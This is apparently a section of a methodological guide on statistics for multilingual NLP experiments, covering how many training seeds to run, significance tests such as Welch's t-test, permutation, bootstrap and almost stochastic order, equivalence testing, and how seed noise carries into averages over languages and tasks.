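The number of runs depends on the smallest gain that matters. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a way to set this threshold regardless of the scale of the scores. They estimate P(A > B), the probability that a run of A beats a run of B, and call A better if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 0.5 and extends above 0.75. If scores are normally distributed and both methods have seed noise σ, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95σ between their means. That is about 0.8 points for mBERT on a typical XNLI language (σ = 0.8) and 1.2 points on named entities (σ = 1.3).

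In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule wrongly found a difference in about 5 percent of cases and missed about 30 percent of the meaningful differences. Comparing single runs gave false alarms in about 10 percent of cases and missed about 75 percent of the meaningful differences. Comparing 50-run averages gave few false alarms but missed about 90 percent of the meaningful differences, because that comparison required a gap of 2σ, chosen to match typical published improvements, however many runs there were.

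### The number of runs

Suppose each method has n runs whose scores have standard deviation σ, and the true gap between the methods is Δ. The measured gap between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At the 5 percent level, the measured gap is significant if it is more than z_α/2 = 1.96 standard errors from zero.

The measured gap will sometimes be smaller than Δ and sometimes larger. The probability that it passes the threshold is the power of the test, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For that, Δ has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because a normal variable falls less than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean, or above it, 80 percent of the time. The number 0.84 is called z_β. The smallest gap that the test will reliably detect is therefore

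Δ = (z_α/2 + z_β) · σ√(2/n)

and solving for n gives the number of runs per method:

n ≈ 2 · ((z_α/2 + z_β) · σ/Δ)²

With the usual 5 and 80 percent, this is 15.7 · (σ/Δ)². The table applies it to three levels of mBERT's seed noise.

| Seed noise σ | Where it occurs | Gap of 0.5 points | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | XNLI, typical language | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.3 | Named entities, typical language | 106 | 27 | 7 |
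| 2.9 | Named entities, Arabic | 528 | 132 | 33 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. Many of these run counts are far higher than researchers can train, so a half-point gain in one noisy language is usually not worth trying to confirm.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed because it treats σ as known, while in practice the researcher estimates it from the same few runs. If that estimate is low, the gap looks more certain than it is. Tests based on the t distribution correct for this by using a higher threshold, which is 2.10 standard errors with ten runs per method and 2.31 with five, instead of 1.96. This adds about one run per method, so 10, 27 and 7 become about 11, 28 and 8.

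Five runs per method, as in the alignment retest, would detect a true 1-point gain about 41 percent of the time when σ is 0.8 and 19 percent of the time when it is 1.3. For five runs to give 80 percent power, the true gain would have to be about 1.6 points at the lower σ and 2.6 points at the higher one.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) applies the same formula to language models trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. σ was about 5 points there, so detecting a 5-point gain would take 16 seeds per method, a 3-point gain 44, and a 2-point gain 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in that field would not hold up, since papers usually use one to three seeds.

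The n in the formula counts training runs. A run tested on 5,010 pairs in each of fifteen languages counts once, even though it produces 75,150 predictions. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns against treating such related observations as independent and advises reducing each run to one number before calculating anything. For a gain in a benchmark average, that number is the run's average over languages, and σ is the standard deviation of those averages across runs.

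Similarly, Verma says that σ has to be the standard deviation between separate runs. Variation in scores between checkpoints of one run can't replace it, and neither can the uncertainty from a finite test set.

Reducing σ sometimes takes less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, storing a model's weights in a 4-bit format reduced σ to about a third, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about seven. Checkpoint averaging could also reduce σ in transfer experiments. In Schmidt and colleagues' question-answering results, it cut the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.2. Taken at face value, that would reduce the number of runs needed by a factor of 25, although the comparison would then be between averaged models.

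### How uncertain σ is

Those two standard deviations each come from only five seeds, which is too few for a precise estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution and s is the standard deviation of n runs, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true σ runs from

s · √((n − 1)/χ²_upper) to s · √((n − 1)/χ²_lower)

where χ²_lower and χ²_upper are the values that cut off 2.5 percent at each end of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs they are 0.48 and 11.14. The table gives the interval as multiples of s.

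| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

If five pilot runs give a standard deviation of 0.8, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3. Because the number of runs needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, detecting a 1-point gap could take as few as 4 runs per method or as many as 83.

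Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show that underestimating σ, the standard deviation across runs, leads researchers to train too few runs. In their example, the true gap between methods is 0.9σ and a one-sided test needs 17 runs per method. A researcher whose pilot underestimates σ by 40 percent would train only 7. If results are normally distributed, about one in six five-run pilots underestimates σ by at least that much. Colas et al. recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the sample-size formula gives.

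Few transfer studies have enough compute for 20 pilot runs. They can start instead from published standard deviations for the same encoder and task, preferably averaged over several languages or methods to reduce the error. But collapsed runs are rare enough that a few seeds may not include one, and then even the averaged standard deviation will be too low.

### Using the same seeds for both methods

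A researcher can train both methods with seeds 1 to 5 and compare them seed by seed. If a seed that is good for one method also tends to be good for the other, part of the noise cancels out when she subtracts the scores. The variance of the difference between two runs with the same seed is

Var(A − B) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

where ρ is now the correlation between the two methods' scores across seeds.

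The five invented Swahili scores from earlier were 49.0, 50.5, 48.2, 51.1 and 49.7. If a new method trained with the same seeds scores 50.6, 50.9, 49.3, 52.4 and 50.3, its mean gain is 1.0 point. If the researcher ignores which scores share a seed, the standard error of this gain is 0.72, so the gain is only 1.4 standard errors. But the differences between scores with the same seed are 1.6, 0.4, 1.1, 1.3 and 0.6. Their standard deviation is 0.49, so the standard error of their mean is 0.22, and the gain is 4.5 standard errors.

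For paired runs, Krishnamachari gives the formula

n ≈ ((z_α/2 + z_β) · s_D/Δ)²

where s_D is the standard deviation of the differences. If both methods have the same σ, this equals the earlier formula multiplied by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs, from 10 to 5 or from 27 to 13, plus about two more to allow for small samples. With a correlation of zero, pairing gains nothing and costs about one extra run, because the test has less information for estimating the noise. A negative correlation makes the difference noisier than with independent runs.

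Giving both programs the same seed doesn't guarantee that their results will be correlated. Suppose the new method adds a layer to the encoder. Its program draws extra random numbers for that layer's starting weights, so every later draw differs from the other program's. The two methods then train on the examples in different orders, and their runs with seed 3 are no more alike than runs with two seeds chosen at random.

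Krishnamachari describes the same problem in computer simulations. The solution is to generate the shared random choices once, reuse them for both methods, and give each method a separate random sequence for its own choices. In cross-lingual transfer, that means saving the order of the training examples and the task layer's starting weights, then loading them for both methods.

Even when paired runs share a starting point and data order, the two methods' scores may be only weakly correlated. Methods that change the weights in different ways can end up with very different weights, and the data order may not affect both in the same direction. Pairing is more likely to help when something that varies between pairs, such as the few-shot examples, has a large effect on both methods. The researcher can check whether it helped by comparing s_D, the standard deviation of the paired differences, with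 the value expected from independent runs, √(σ_A² + σ_B²), where σ_A and σ_B are the methods' standard deviations. A handful of pairs gives only a rough estimate. Readers need the score for every seed to make this comparison, because each method's mean and standard deviation aren't enough.

### Fixing the number in advance

At the 5 percent significance level, one comparison in twenty between equal methods will seem to show a difference. Colas and colleagues trained the same reinforcement-learning program in two groups of five seeds each. A t-test between the groups gave p = 0.031, meaning that equal algorithms would produce a gap at least that large about 3 percent of the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports a similar result from ten runs of one algorithm, split into two groups of five.

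Adding seeds until the result is significant makes false positives more common. If two methods are equal, a researcher who tests after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 runs per method, stopping as soon as the test finds a difference, will find one about 14 percent of the time. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) point out in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that this practice, known as "sampling to a foregone conclusion", will always produce a significant result if continued for long enough.

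The simplest protection is to choose the number of runs before seeing any comparison. Researchers can also check results along the way if they plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each one. For example, running five tests at the 1 percent significance level keeps the total risk of a false positive at or below 5 percent.

Ulmer and colleagues' advice to adapt the number of runs to the observed variance is compatible with this. Their method adds a constant to the scores of existing runs to make a second set, then repeatedly resamples both sets to see how often a test detects the difference. If it rarely does, they advise training more runs. The decision depends on the noise and a gap that the researcher chose, not on whether the new method is ahead. It is safest to do this with runs of the baseline, before training the new method.

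The gap used to calculate the number of runs should also not come from the pilot. A gap measured over a few runs may be much too large by chance, and then the calculation gives too few runs. In a worked example, Colas and colleagues trained two algorithms five times each and calculated that they would need 10 runs to detect the gap they had just measured. With 10 runs, the difference was significant, but the measured gap could have been too large. Krishnamachari instead uses the smallest improvement the researcher would care about.

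The researcher should also decide beforehand what to do with failed runs. Krishnamachari advises against excluding a run because its score was bad, and recommends reporting how many runs were excluded and why. In a transfer experiment, the rule might exclude runs in which training on English failed, but it shouldn't exclude a run that did well in English and badly in Arabic, because that variation is part of what the experiment measures.

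### Why detected gains are often too large

A study with too few runs will usually miss a real gain. When it does detect one, its estimate of the gain tends to be too large, because only an unusually large measured gap can pass the threshold for significance.

On a typical XNLI language, as noted for the alignment retest, five runs per method would detect a true gain of half a point only about one time in six. Even with σ known exactly, a measured gap must reach 0.99 points to be significant, and significant gaps average about 1.3 points, 2.5 times the true gain. About one in a hundred significant gaps has the wrong sign, so the better method appears worse. With 40 runs per method, power rises to 80 percent and the average significant gap falls to 0.56 points.

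Card and colleagues found the same pattern for test sets that are too small. In their example, a new model is truly 2 points better than an old one, and the two agree on 90 percent of items. With 500 test items, power is about 25 percent, and significant results exaggerate the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000, power rises to nearly 80 percent and the factor falls to 1.1. They didn't study variation between training runs because too few papers reported it.

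If researchers mainly publish significant results, published gains will be too large on average, even when every method works. A retest will then often find a smaller gain, and if it has only enough runs to detect the published gain, it may fail to detect the true one. In the half-point example above, planning for the exaggerated gain of 1.3 points would suggest about 6 runs per method, but detecting the true gain takes about 40.

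## Testing whether a difference between two methods exceeds the noise

After training both methods several times, a researcher must decide whether the gap between their mean scores is larger than seed noise would produce. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability that equal methods would produce a gap at least as large. The gap is usually called significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The tests below use one score per run, either for one language or for a fixed average over languages.

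### Two runs of one method can differ significantly

Many papers report one training run per method and run the significance test over the test items instead. This test shows whether one trained model would probably beat the other on new items of the same kind. For two models tested on the same N items, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is about √(d/N), where d is the share of items that only one of them gets right. If d is 10 percent on the 5,010 XNLI test pairs, the standard error is 0.45 points, and any gap above 0.88 points is significant at the 5 percent level.

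Two runs of the same method, with seed noise of 0.8 points, will differ by more than the significance threshold of 0.88 points about 44 percent of the time. A larger test set makes these false positives more common. With four times as many items, the threshold would halve but the runs would differ almost as much as before, so about two thirds of such comparisons would be significant.

Reimers and Gurevych measured how often significance tests produce false positives by comparing a tagging network with itself, so that any significant difference was a false positive. The table gives the share of comparisons with p below 0.05, which should be about 5 percent for a sound procedure. The first two columns come from a test over items, and the last two from tests over the scores of 25 runs per group.

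| Task | Single runs | Best of 50 runs | 25 runs, Welch's t-test | 25 runs, Wilcoxon test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (ACE 2005) | 29.0% | 24.9% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Events (ACE 2005) | 34.5% | 29.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Phrases (CoNLL 2000) | 18.4% | 15.8% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| English named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 31.0% | 21.7% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| German named entities (CoNLL 2003) | 33.2% | 25.7% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
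| German named entities (GermEval 2014) | 26.8% | 16.7% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Events (TempEval 3) | 10.7% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

On the ACE events task, a gap of about 2.0 F1 points was enough to be statistically significant in a test over items. But 5% of pairs of runs differed by more than 4.3 points, and the largest gap was 9.0. Choosing runs by their development scores helped little, because two models with the same development score could differ by up to 3.7 points on the test set.

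Averaging scores over several runs reduces the noise. On ACE events, one comparison in twenty showed a gap of more than 4.3 points with single runs, 1.9 points with five runs per group, and 1.0 point with twenty.

### Welch's t-test

Welch's t-test divides the gap between two means by its standard error:

t = (x̄_A − x̄_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

Here x̄ is a method's mean score, s its standard deviation over runs and n its number of runs. The test allows the two methods to have different amounts of noise. The value that t must exceed depends on the degrees of freedom, ν, which reflect how well the runs determine the noise:

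ν = (s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)² / [ (s_A²/n_A)²/(n_A − 1) + (s_B²/n_B)²/(n_B − 1) ]

With five runs per method, ν lies between 4 and 8, and the threshold at the 5 percent level lies between 2.78 and 2.31.

Because the test needs only means, standard deviations and numbers of runs, readers can apply it to published results. In the alignment retest by Wu and Dredze, mBERT scored 78.3 ± 0.5 on part-of-speech tagging over five seeds without alignment and 79.0 ± 0.7 with strong contrastive alignment, a gain of 0.7 points. The standard error of the gain is √(0.7²/5 + 0.5²/5) = 0.38, so t is 0.7/0.38 = 1.8. This is below the threshold of 2.35 for 7.2 degrees of freedom (p = 0.11), so the gain is not significant.

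Linear mapping with the OPUS-100 text scored 80.1 ± 0.4. The gain is 1.8 points, with a standard error of 0.29, a t of about 6.3 and a p-value of about 0.0003. Seed noise is therefore a very poor explanation for the gain, although both the mapping and the frozen encoder may have contributed to it.

Both calculations treat the "±" figure as the standard deviation of the nine-language average, but it is the mean of the languages' standard deviations. That mean can't be smaller than the standard deviation of the average and is probably larger, so the correct t values are at least as high as these. If the languages' scores varied independently, t for strong alignment would be about 5, so that gain might be significant after all. Readers would need each run's average to settle this. Those averages would also allow a paired test, since Wu and Dredze used the same five seeds for every model.

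### One standard deviation and overlapping error bars

Strong alignment improves tagging by 0.7 points. This is a notable change under Wu and Dredze's rule, because it is larger than the baseline's standard deviation of 0.5, but it isn't significant under the t-test above. Another common rule is to check whether error bars overlap. The table compares these rules for two methods with five runs each and the same standard deviation, s.

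| Rule for calling a gap real | Smallest gap that passes | p-value of that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bars of one standard error don't overlap | 0.9s | 0.20 |
| The new mean is one standard deviation above the baseline | 1.0s | 0.15 |
| Welch's t-test at the 5 percent level | 1.5s | 0.05 |
| Bars of one standard deviation don't overlap | 2.0s | 0.01 |
| 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap | 2.5s | 0.004 |

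Two scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap. In parsing, XLM-R base scored 57.3 ± 0.6 without alignment and 56.2 ± 0.7 with L2 alignment. These ranges overlap, but the difference is significant (t = 2.7, p = 0.03).

Rules based on the standard deviation also ignore the number of runs. A gap of one standard deviation gives a p-value of 0.15 with five runs per method and 0.003 with twenty. Requiring a gap of at least one standard deviation is therefore too lenient when there are few runs, and when there are many it excludes smaller gains that the data support well.

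### Permutation tests

Dror, Shlomov and Reichart (2019), in *Deep Dominance*, object that Welch's t-test assumes normally distributed scores, which nobody has confirmed for neural networks. A permutation test avoids this assumption by repeatedly shuffling the scores between the two methods at random and counting how often the gap is at least as large as the measured one.

In the invented Swahili example from the previous section, the baseline scored 49.0, 50.5, 48.2, 51.1 and 49.7, and the new method scored 50.6, 50.9, 49.3, 52.4 and 50.3, a mean gain of 1.0 point. The ten scores can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. In 54 of them, the group means differ by at least 1.0 point in either direction. The permutation p-value is therefore 54/252 = 0.21, close to the 0.20 from Welch's t-test.

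If the two methods share seeds, the researcher swaps scores only within each pair. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps. Because the new method won with every seed, only two patterns, no swaps and all swaps, give a gap of at least 1.0 point in either direction. The p-value is therefore 2/32 = 0.0625, the lowest two-sided value possible with five pairs, however large the gain. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the paired differences, has the same limit. Reimers and Gurevych note that it needs at least six runs to reach the 5 percent level and eight to reach the 1 percent level.

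A paired t-test on these scores gives a p-value of 0.01. The p-value can fall below 0.0625 because the test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five differences are too few to check that assumption.

An unpaired permutation test with five runs per method can give a p-value as low as 2/252 = 0.008. With three runs per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six scores between the methods, so the p-value is never below 0.10. The test also assumes that, if there is no difference between the methods, their scores have the same distribution, including the same spread.

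For unpaired runs, the Mann-Whitney U test compares ranks instead of means. Reimers and Gurevych recommend it for testing whether a run of method A beats a run of method B more than half the time. This can give a different answer from comparing means, because A can usually win by half a point and still have the lower mean if one run in ten scores far below the rest.

### The bootstrap

A bootstrap test treats a method's measured scores as if they were its whole distribution. The researcher draws five scores at random from the baseline's five scores, putting each one back before the next draw. She does the same for the new method, calculates the gap between the two means, and repeats the whole process about 10,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the gaps form an interval for the gain. If the interval excludes zero, the gain is significant.

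For the Swahili scores, the bootstrap interval is roughly −0.3 to 2.3 points, while Welch's t-test gives −0.7 to 2.7. The bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Resampled scores vary less than scores from new training runs would, and with five scores their standard deviation is smaller by a factor of √(4/5). The bootstrap also doesn't account for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from five runs. Both errors shrink with more runs.

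### Almost stochastic order

Dror and colleagues propose comparing the two methods' entire score distributions. Method A is stochastically larger than method B if A's scores are at least as high at every quantile, from the worst runs to the best. Real methods rarely meet this condition, so the test for almost stochastic order measures how far they depart from it.

With equal numbers of runs, the researcher sorts each method's scores and compares them rank by rank. If a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th lowest scores of A and B, the violation ratio is

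ε = Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)² over the ranks where A is lower / Σ (a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎)² over all ranks

The ratio is 0 if A is ahead at every rank where the two differ and 1 if B is. For the Swahili scores, the new method leads by 1.1, 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3 points, so ε is 0. If its worst run had scored 47.2 instead of 49.3, the first difference would be −1.0, and ε would be 1.00/5.35 = 0.19.

To allow for the small number of runs, the researcher resamples both sets of scores as in the bootstrap and recalculates the ratio each time. At the 5 percent level, the upper bound on the true ratio is

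ε_min = ε + 1.645 · (standard deviation of the resampled ratios)

She calls A better if ε_min is below a threshold, which Dror and colleagues set at 0.5. The value ε_min is not a p-value.

Dror and colleagues applied the test to 510 earlier comparisons of tagging networks and got a winner in every one. They got a winner in 49 percent of the comparisons by requiring a higher mean and a smaller standard deviation, and in only 1 percent with the Mann-Whitney test. They take this as evidence that their test is powerful. But nobody knows which method was better in these comparisons, so the results don't show how many of the winners were correct. In the examples they describe, each method had between 41 and 3,898 scores, far more than a transfer study can collect.

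One of these examples compares training a named-entity recognition network with and without a form of dropout. Dropout gave a higher mean F1, 88.5 against 87.7, and a higher median, but almost stochastic order ranked training without dropout as better. The worst run scored 1.2 with dropout and 55.5 without it. Because the ratio squares the differences, a few collapsed runs can outweigh many small wins. Someone who can train only once might also choose to train without dropout, but someone who would notice a collapsed run and train again would probably prefer dropout.

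### Error rates with five runs

In *deep-significance*, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022) compared these tests on simulated scores. They first drew both sets of scores from the same normal distribution and counted false positives. Then they drew the sets from two normal distributions whose means differed by a third of a standard deviation, and counted how often each test missed the difference. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an advantage of A over B.

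| Test | False positives, 5 runs | False positives, 20 runs | Missed, 5 runs | Missed, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t-test | 4.8% | 4.6% | 88% | 73% |
| Bootstrap | 8.5% | 5.8% | 80% | 71% |
| Permutation | 2.9% | 4.7% | 92% | 74% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 2.9% | 4.3% | 93% | 75% |
| Mann-Whitney U | 5.6% | 4.7% | 88% | 75% |
| Almost stochastic order, threshold 0.2 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 87% | 85% |
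| Almost stochastic order, threshold 0.5 | 21.6% | 17.0% | 65% | 44% |

Student's t-test, the older version, assumes equal noise in both methods. With five runs, all the tests missed most differences of a third of a standard deviation, which is only about 0.3 points on a typical XNLI language. The bootstrap missed fewer than the t-test, but its false positive rate exceeded the intended 5 percent. In their guide to experimental standards, Ulmer and colleagues suggest the bootstrap for small samples, but these results don't support using it for samples as small as five.

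With a threshold of 0.5, the almost stochastic order test gave a false positive more than one time in five when the two methods were identical. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen therefore recommend 0.2. *Kompetencer* (2022), which studies transfer from English to Danish in classifying the skills listed in job postings, used five seeds and the looser threshold of 0.5. It also corrected for the number of comparisons, which makes false positives less likely.

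In the simulations with twenty runs and the recommended threshold, almost stochastic order missed 85 percent of the differences, the permutation test 74 percent and the bootstrap 71 percent. The last two tests therefore had more power than almost stochastic order, although the documentation of the *deep-significance* software says they have less.

The simulations also bear on Dror and colleagues' objection to the t-test. With five scores per method, the t-test's false-positive rate was 5.3 percent for a heavy-tailed distribution and 5.4 percent for a skewed one, compared with 11.0 and 10.7 percent for the bootstrap. Moderate departures from normality therefore seem to do the t-test little harm. But a single collapsed run can raise the standard deviation so much that the test misses a real gain.

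With five runs per method, Welch's t-test is a reasonable default if the researcher looks at the individual scores first. If one run has collapsed, she can add a rank-based test and report both results. She shouldn't try several tests and report only the one with the lowest p-value.

### Resampling runs and test items together

All these tests treat the test set as fixed. They can show that a method is better on the 5,010 Swahili pairs in XNLI, but a claim about Swahili inference in general also has to allow for test-set sampling error. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a bootstrap that covers both this error and the variation between runs. It requires the result of every run on every test item.

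1. Draw five runs of each method with replacement. If the runs form pairs, draw the same pairs for both methods. Otherwise, draw separately for each.
2. Draw 5,010 test items with replacement, and use the same items for every run of both methods.
3. Calculate each method's mean score over the drawn runs and items, and subtract one mean from the other.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The share of gaps below zero is a one-sided p-value, and the middle 95 percent of gaps form an interval for the gain.

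Using the same items for both methods matters because a hard item tends to lower both scores, so much of its effect cancels out of the difference. If the score is an average over XNLI's languages, the researcher should draw each item together with all its translations. Otherwise she would treat fifteen versions of one sentence pair as unrelated items. Questions about the same passage should also be drawn together.

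Sellam and colleagues tested two ways of reducing gender bias in English BERT, with 25 pretraining seeds for each. The first continues pretraining an existing model on text with swapped pronouns, and the second pretrains a new model from scratch on such text. They measured bias as a correlation over 60 occupations, which averaged 0.256 for the first method and 0.192 for the second. The p-value for this difference depended on what they resampled.

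| Resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

When the test accounts only for variation between seeds, the second approach looks clearly better, but the difference is no longer significant once the test also accounts for having only 60 occupations. Training more models wouldn't have helped much, because extra runs don't reduce the uncertainty from having so few occupations.

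The same experiments show the value of pairing. Before any treatment, the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across seeds, and after continued pretraining it ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. The ranges overlap, but each treated model started from one of the untreated ones, so the models can be compared in pairs. Resampling these pairs gave a mean reduction of 0.162 with a p-value of 0.001.

The proof that this method works requires many runs as well as many items. With five runs, the method underestimates seed noise for the same reasons as the ordinary bootstrap, so a p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence. The proof also covers only scores that are averages over items, such as accuracy, though Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for many other measures. For F1, the researcher would recalculate the whole score on each drawn set of sentences.

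### The size of a gain

A p-value doesn't show how large a gain is. If seed noise is 0.8 points and a researcher trains each method 500 times, a gain of 0.2 points will be highly significant, though few people would change methods for it. A confidence interval gives the range of gains that fit the data:

(x̄_A − x̄_B) ± t* · √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B)

where t* is the threshold from Welch's t-test. If the "±" figures are again taken at face value, the interval for linear mapping in tagging is 1.1 to 2.5 points. For strong alignment it is −0.2 to 1.6 points. The second gain is not significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 0.2 points, no change, or an improvement of 1.6 points that would be well worth having.

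Ulmer and colleagues also recommend considering the size of an effect, and they cite the criticism that strictly dividing results into "significant" and "not significant" encourages researchers to publish only positive ones. P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 provide nearly the same evidence. Ulmer and colleagues mention Bayesian analysis as an alternative that describes uncertainty about the gain directly, but it requires the researcher to specify a statistical model of the scores and what she believed before seeing them.

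### Showing that two methods are equally good

A non-significant result can mean that two methods are equal or that there were too few runs to tell them apart. To support a claim of equality, the researcher must first choose an equivalence margin, m, the largest difference she would consider unimportant. She can start with the smallest gain worth detecting, which she used to plan the number of runs. She then calculates a 90 percent confidence interval for the gap. If the whole interval lies between −m and +m, the methods are equivalent within that margin. The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a gap below −m and one against a gap above +m.

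In parsing, XLM-R base scored 57.3 ± 0.6 without alignment and 57.4 ± 0.4 with weak contrastive alignment. The 90 percent interval for the difference is −0.5 to 0.7 points, which is narrow enough to show equivalence within 1 point but not within half a point. For strong alignment in tagging, the interval is about 0.0 to 1.4 points, so the data show neither a difference nor equivalence within 1 point.

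Showing equivalence takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of the same size. If the methods are truly equal, 80 percent power requires about

n ≈ 17.1 · (σ/m)²

runs per method. With seed noise of 0.8 points, that is 11 runs for a margin of 1 point and 44 for half a point. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, since she could otherwise widen it until the interval fits.

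Szymański and Gorman (2020) use a Bayesian comparison to estimate the probability that one model will outperform another and the probability that the two will be practically equivalent. They applied it to six English part-of-speech taggers on two datasets. They used cross-validation, which tests on each part of the data in turn after training on the rest, instead of changing only the seed. Their probabilities therefore describe how the taggers compare when the training and test data change, which is a broader question than whether one method beats another on a benchmark's fixed test set.

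## Drawing one conclusion from many languages and tasks

Researchers usually summarize cross-lingual transfer results as one average over languages, and sometimes over tasks as well. Even an average over fourteen languages can retain much of the seed noise, because the same trained model is tested in every language. A run that ends at unlucky weights can score low in many languages at once, so good luck in one language won't necessarily cancel bad luck in another.

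### Noise that languages share

Suppose the score in each of L languages has seed noise σ, and the scores in any two languages have correlation ρ across runs. The variance of a run's average is

Var(average) = σ² · (1 + (L − 1)ρ) / L

With σ = 1.5, L = 14 and ρ = 0.5, the variance of the average is 2.25 × 7.5/14 = 1.21, so its standard deviation is 1.1 points. If the languages varied independently, the standard deviation would be 0.4. Adding more languages barely reduces it, because it can't fall below σ√ρ, which is 1.06 here.

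| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation, 14 languages | Standard deviation, 100 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.35 | 1.34 |

Papers rarely report this correlation, and a conclusion can depend on it. Wu and Dredze's retest found that strong contrastive alignment improved mBERT's tagging. The t value for that gain is between 1.8 and about 5, depending on how much noise the nine languages share. With a correlation of 0.5, it would be 2.4, just above the threshold of 2.35.

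*Subword Segmentation and a Single Bridge Language Affect Zero-Shot Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured how much average scores vary between training runs. It trained one translation model three times and tested it on the language pairs in its training data and on unseen pairs. Average BLEU differed between runs by at most 0.24 points on the trained pairs, but by up to 6.28 on the unseen pairs, with a standard deviation of 3.14, so averaging had not removed the noise. The suggested cause is much the same as the under-specification that Wu and colleagues describe.

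The correlation can differ between pairs of languages, and it can be negative. A researcher with several runs doesn't have to estimate it, because the standard deviation of the runs' averages already accounts for it.

Averaging over tasks removes more noise, because each task has its own fine-tuning runs. If the tasks vary independently, the variance of an average over T tasks is the sum of their variances divided by T². Even if languages shared all their noise, mBERT's average over the four tasks of the alignment retest would have a standard deviation of √(0.8² + 1.3² + 0.5² + 0.4²)/4 = 0.41 points. The named-entity task accounts for over 60 percent of that variance. The calculation fails if the tasks share an earlier stage of training. For example, if a researcher aligns an encoder once and then fine-tunes it on four tasks, an unlucky alignment run affects all four scores.

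### The same benchmark or new languages

A gain in a benchmark's languages may not extend to others. To separate these questions, Sälevä and colleagues write a model's score as a sum:

score = overall mean + effect of the language + effect of the seed + effect of the test sample

If the effects of language, seed and test set are independent, the variance of a score is ν² + σ² + τ², where ν is the standard deviation between languages, σ between seeds and τ between resampled test sets. Repeated runs on the original test set give an estimate of σ. The estimate of τ comes from resampling the test items, calculating the standard deviation over the resampled sets for each run, and averaging over the runs.

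Their study of named entity recognition uses 61 datasets in 51 languages. They fine-tuned mBERT, XLM-R and Glot500, an encoder for about 500 languages, with ten seeds. They trained each encoder either separately on each dataset or on all the training sets combined, with the largest ones cut down. The same analysis applies even though this is not zero-shot transfer. The table gives the standard deviations in F1 points, with σ and τ averaged over the datasets.

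| Encoder | Training data | Between datasets (ν) | Between seeds (σ) | Between resampled test sets (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | separate | 8.27 | 1.59 | 1.27 |
| Glot500 | combined | 6.30 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| mBERT | separate | 9.95 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| mBERT | combined | 14.38 | 0.81 | 1.47 |
| XLM-R | separate | 7.13 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| XLM-R | combined | 6.31 | 0.64 | 1.18 |

The uncertainty of a comparison depends less on ν than on how much the gap between the methods varies from dataset to dataset.

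Combining the training sets raised Glot500's average score by 2.01 points. Sälevä and colleagues simulated repetitions of this comparison by drawing one score for each dataset from its 1,000 combinations of seed and resampled test set. The gain was 3.97 standard errors with all 61 datasets and 1.35 standard errors when each simulation used ten datasets chosen at random.

The figure of 3.97 measures how reliably the gain would reappear if someone retrained the models and drew new test items for the same 61 datasets. The figure of 1.35 measures how reliably it would appear on a benchmark of ten datasets from this collection. If the simulated gains are normally distributed, about one in eleven such benchmarks would show a loss.

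Most of the drop from 3.97 to 1.35 standard errors comes from using fewer datasets rather than from generalising to new languages. An average over ten datasets is √6.1 times as noisy as an average over 61, which by itself would cut 3.97 to about 1.6. The remaining drop implies that the true gain varies between datasets with a standard deviation of roughly 2.8 points. If the 61 datasets were a random sample of all the datasets of interest, the gain would still be about 3.3 standard errors.

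The result for mBERT is much less likely to generalise. Combining the training sets lowered its average by 3.60 points, which is 9.99 standard errors on the full benchmark but only 0.73 with ten randomly chosen datasets. The smaller number of datasets alone would reduce 9.99 only to about 4, so the loss must differ greatly between datasets. Estimated in the same way as for Glot500, the loss is about 1.7 standard errors when the 61 datasets are treated as a random sample. Combining the data clearly hurts mBERT on this benchmark, but there is only weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

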